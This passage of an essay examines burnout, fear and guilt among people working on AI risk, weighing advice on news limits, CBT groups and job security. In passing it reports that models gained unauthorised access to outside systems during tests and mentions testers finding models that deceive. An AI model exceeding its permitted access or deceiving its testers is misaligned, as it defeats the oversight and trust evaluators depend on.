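One commenter pointed out that the belief that distresses people, that the stakes are high and too few others are helping, is also why they change careers and work hard. Someone who stopped believing it would probably sleep better, but might also return to their old career. So distress and effort rising together doesn't show that one causes the other.

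This distinction affects what the engineer should do. If terror exhausts people directly, she should avoid the exercises that produce it. If it exhausts them mainly by making them overwork, she could be quite frightened and still be all right as long as she went home at six. If believing the stakes are high is enough to make her overwork, she will need to go home at six even if she stays calm.

A study that followed new recruits for two years could help tell these apart. Every month, researchers would record each recruit's fear, risk estimate, working hours and contract type, then check which changed before burnout began.

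### Whether alarm harms judgement

Burnout takes months to develop, but alarm might make people think worse straight away. In the laboratory experiments on drug side effects, people paid less attention to probabilities when an outcome was upsetting. The student reported a more general loss of clear thinking.

Greenberg asks people to imagine a dial that controls how much fear they feel, an idea he takes from the psychologist David Burns. Rodriguez was inclined to think that constant fear was the correct response to the size of the problem, but when Greenberg asked where she would set the dial, she said far down, though not at zero. Even when a danger is large, a small amount of fear can be more useful for dealing with it. For example, a pilot whose engine fails has good reason to be terrified, but she can respond better if she is calm.

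Valentine helped found CFAR, the organisation behind internal double crux. In a 2022 forum essay, *Here's the exit*, he argued that many people consumed by AI doom are distressed for older reasons that have little to do with AI. He thinks that dwelling on doom gives them an explanation for the distress and a way to avoid feeling it directly. He compares this to an addiction and urges people to calm their bodies before they think about AI.

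He argues that the body's emergency response helps when survival depends on what a person does in the next few minutes. Someone whose heart is pounding over AI while they sit at a desk is, in his view, misperceiving their situation. The AI safety researcher who felt a calm sadness about the catastrophe reached a similar conclusion about panic.

This explanation may describe some people well, but it has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. Someone drawn to frightening ideas by a frightening childhood can still pick one that is true. The explanation is also hard to test. PauseAI treats calm about AI as a sign that people are avoiding something painful, and Valentine treats alarm the same way. An outsider can't tell from someone's mood which explanation fits, and would do better to look at that person's reasons.

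Anna Salamon, another founder of CFAR, suggests in a 2022 essay that people deciding how to change their lives in response to an "emergency" should consider how long it will last. Someone with an essay due tomorrow can skip sleep, exercise and seeing friends because they can catch up next week, but if they do this for years, they will lose their health and friends long before the emergency is over.

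She also asks how well people understand what needs doing. People in a burning house know they should get out, and hurrying helps. Nobody knows how to make superintelligent AI safe, so people need spare time and curiosity to notice that a plan is wrong or to come up with a better one. A researcher who gives up everything except the current project may finish it sooner but never realise it was the wrong project.

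Both arguments are weaker when the deadline is real and the task is clear. Testers at the AI Security Institute may have days to test a model before its release. In August 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic reported that models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, and anyone who discovers such a breach should act within minutes. Salamon accepts that people can borrow from their future for a short time, but this becomes a problem when releases come too close together for people to recover.

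Someone who expects a catastrophe within two years could justify working much harder than usual. But if it hasn't happened by then, they will need to keep working in year three. Someone who puts the chance of a catastrophe in those two years at 10% should expect to be in that position.

Being too detached might harm judgement as well. A commenter on the student's post knew several people whose mental health had suffered badly after they took pessimistic beliefs about AI to heart. The commenter was reluctant to tell anyone to stay detached from such beliefs, but thought that fully feeling them seemed really bad too. The student replied that nobody had to change their beliefs, and that people who can act on a belief without feeling it may do better not to try to feel it. The student accepted that staying detached could make some people less accurate. Feeling the risk had slightly improved the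 student's own views on AI safety, but had made them worse at forming true beliefs overall.

Detachment could make testers less thorough. A tester who feels nothing when a model deceives her might record it as one of forty failures and move on. If it alarmed her, she might ask what else the model had lied about. An organisation can get some of that benefit without alarming anyone, for example by requiring a second person to investigate every case of deception. Such rules cover only problems someone anticipated, so mild unease about the unexpected may still be worth keeping.

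Another commenter thought it depends on the job. Someone looking for radically new ideas may benefit from acting more confident than they are, while someone who gives advice needs accurate probabilities. The commenter tried to raise their own confidence at the level of alief without changing their beliefs. The student recommends the reverse for fear, and neither approach has been tested.

### What might protect people

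#### Limiting the news

Greenberg subscribes to a service that sends him one news story a day. For people who work on AI and need to know more, he suggests choosing a few trusted sources and ignoring the rest. Once they trust those sources to cover anything important, they no longer need to check for news constantly. He guesses that at least 97% of worrying articles only remind readers of a danger they already knew about.

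Constant checking could also keep the fear going. Greenberg has a friend who is afraid of flying and flies regularly, but only after studying the weather reports. If the weather looks doubtful, he cancels. He therefore learns only that flying is safe for someone who checks the weather obsessively. Imaginal exposure reduces fear partly because therapists stop patients from avoiding the most frightening parts. Someone who scrolls through AI news repeatedly encounters what frightens them, but always while looking for reassurance.

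The comparison with flying is imperfect, because flying is safe and Greenberg doesn't think AI is. But checking the news doesn't make the engineer safer, so she can give up most of it. His evidence is his own experience and what psychologists know about anxiety in general, not a trial with people who work on AI. His advice fits the surveys in which people who followed climate news were more anxious, although anxiety may also lead people to look for more news.

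Limits on news also help least when exposure to AI risk is part of the job. A biochemist at the AI Security Institute who deletes every news app still has to test what new models know about viruses. She might instead alternate weeks of testing for dangerous knowledge with weeks of more routine work.

#### Working without guilt

*Replacing Guilt* is a series of essays by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the danger from superintelligent AI. Soares thinks that people who drive themselves with guilt often work badly and suffer needlessly. He advises them to stop doing things merely because they "should", work out what they care about, and let that motivate them. When they fail, he suggests they look for the pattern behind the failure and change it without punishing themselves. He also regards rest as an ordinary part of working well and thinks nobody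 has to earn it.

Guilt was reported by 56% of Greenberg's respondents, so many people could use such advice if it works. Soares's essays rely on argument and his own experience, so the main sign that they help is their popularity. But readers can like an essay without changing how they work.

Greenberg gives similar advice. He borrows the terms "dirty fuel" for harsh self-criticism and "clean fuel" for motives without the psychological harm, such as curiosity or working with friends. He admits that self-criticism often gets results, which is why people are afraid to give it up, so he suggests trying other motives on small tasks first. The engineer could work alone one Saturday because she feels she ought to, work with a friend the next because it's more fun, and compare what she finished each day.

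For people who feel that nothing they do matters, Greenberg recommends *behavioural activation*, a treatment for depression. They list activities they used to enjoy, predict how much they will enjoy each one now, do it anyway and then rate how much they enjoyed it. They usually enjoy it more than they predicted. Greenberg calls this one of the most effective treatments for depression, so it has better support than most of the advice here, but the evidence comes from depressed patients.

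#### Groups and therapists

*Cognitive behavioural therapy* (CBT) teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. It is among the best-tested treatments for anxiety and depression. Rethink Wellbeing, a charity that works with effective altruists, runs free CBT groups led by trained peers rather than therapists. Its operations lead says that results from earlier groups suggest participants gain 4 to 8 productive hours a week.

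That would be 10% to 20% of a 40-hour week, which is a lot for a short course. But the figure comes from the provider and concerns ambitious altruists in general, not people in AI safety. People also tend to join such a group when things are at their worst, and many would have improved over the next two months without it. If a group has more applicants than places, Rethink Wellbeing could choose participants at random and compare them with those left on the waiting list. An outside researcher could count finished work instead of asking people how productive they felt.

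CBT also needs some adjustment for people who work on AI risk. A therapist may ask an anxious patient to weigh the evidence for their fear, because many fears shrink under this scrutiny. Greenberg thinks this is unhelpful for someone who has already spent years weighing the evidence on AI and concluded that the danger is real. A therapist could instead ask whether the patient's evidence supports a belief such as "if I take Sunday off, it will be my fault".

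A shortage of therapists and coaches may not be the main obstacle to getting help. One directory for effective altruists lists about 80. A coach who has worked in that community for nearly five years had received only about a dozen enquiries from it outside conferences, and took on fewer than half of those people. But someone in AI safety who had looked for a therapist said the existing lists hadn't helped them much. People may not know about the services, or may think their work is too important to give up an hour a week.

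#### Changing the job

If insecure contracts and constant deadlines cause much of the burnout, teaching people to manage their feelings doesn't address its causes. Organisations could offer longer contracts, give testers more time, and train managers to set clear expectations. Bene argues that changes like these are easier to make while the field is young, and that one change by a funder could help hundreds of people.

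The commenter who disagreed with him noted that universities have known about their mental health problems for decades and haven't solved them. But most universities never offered young researchers secure jobs, so their failure doesn't show that secure jobs wouldn't help. A funder of AI safety fellowships could test whether they do by giving a random half of next year's fellows 12-month contracts instead of 3-month ones, then asking all the fellows a year later how they are sleeping and whether they still work in the field.
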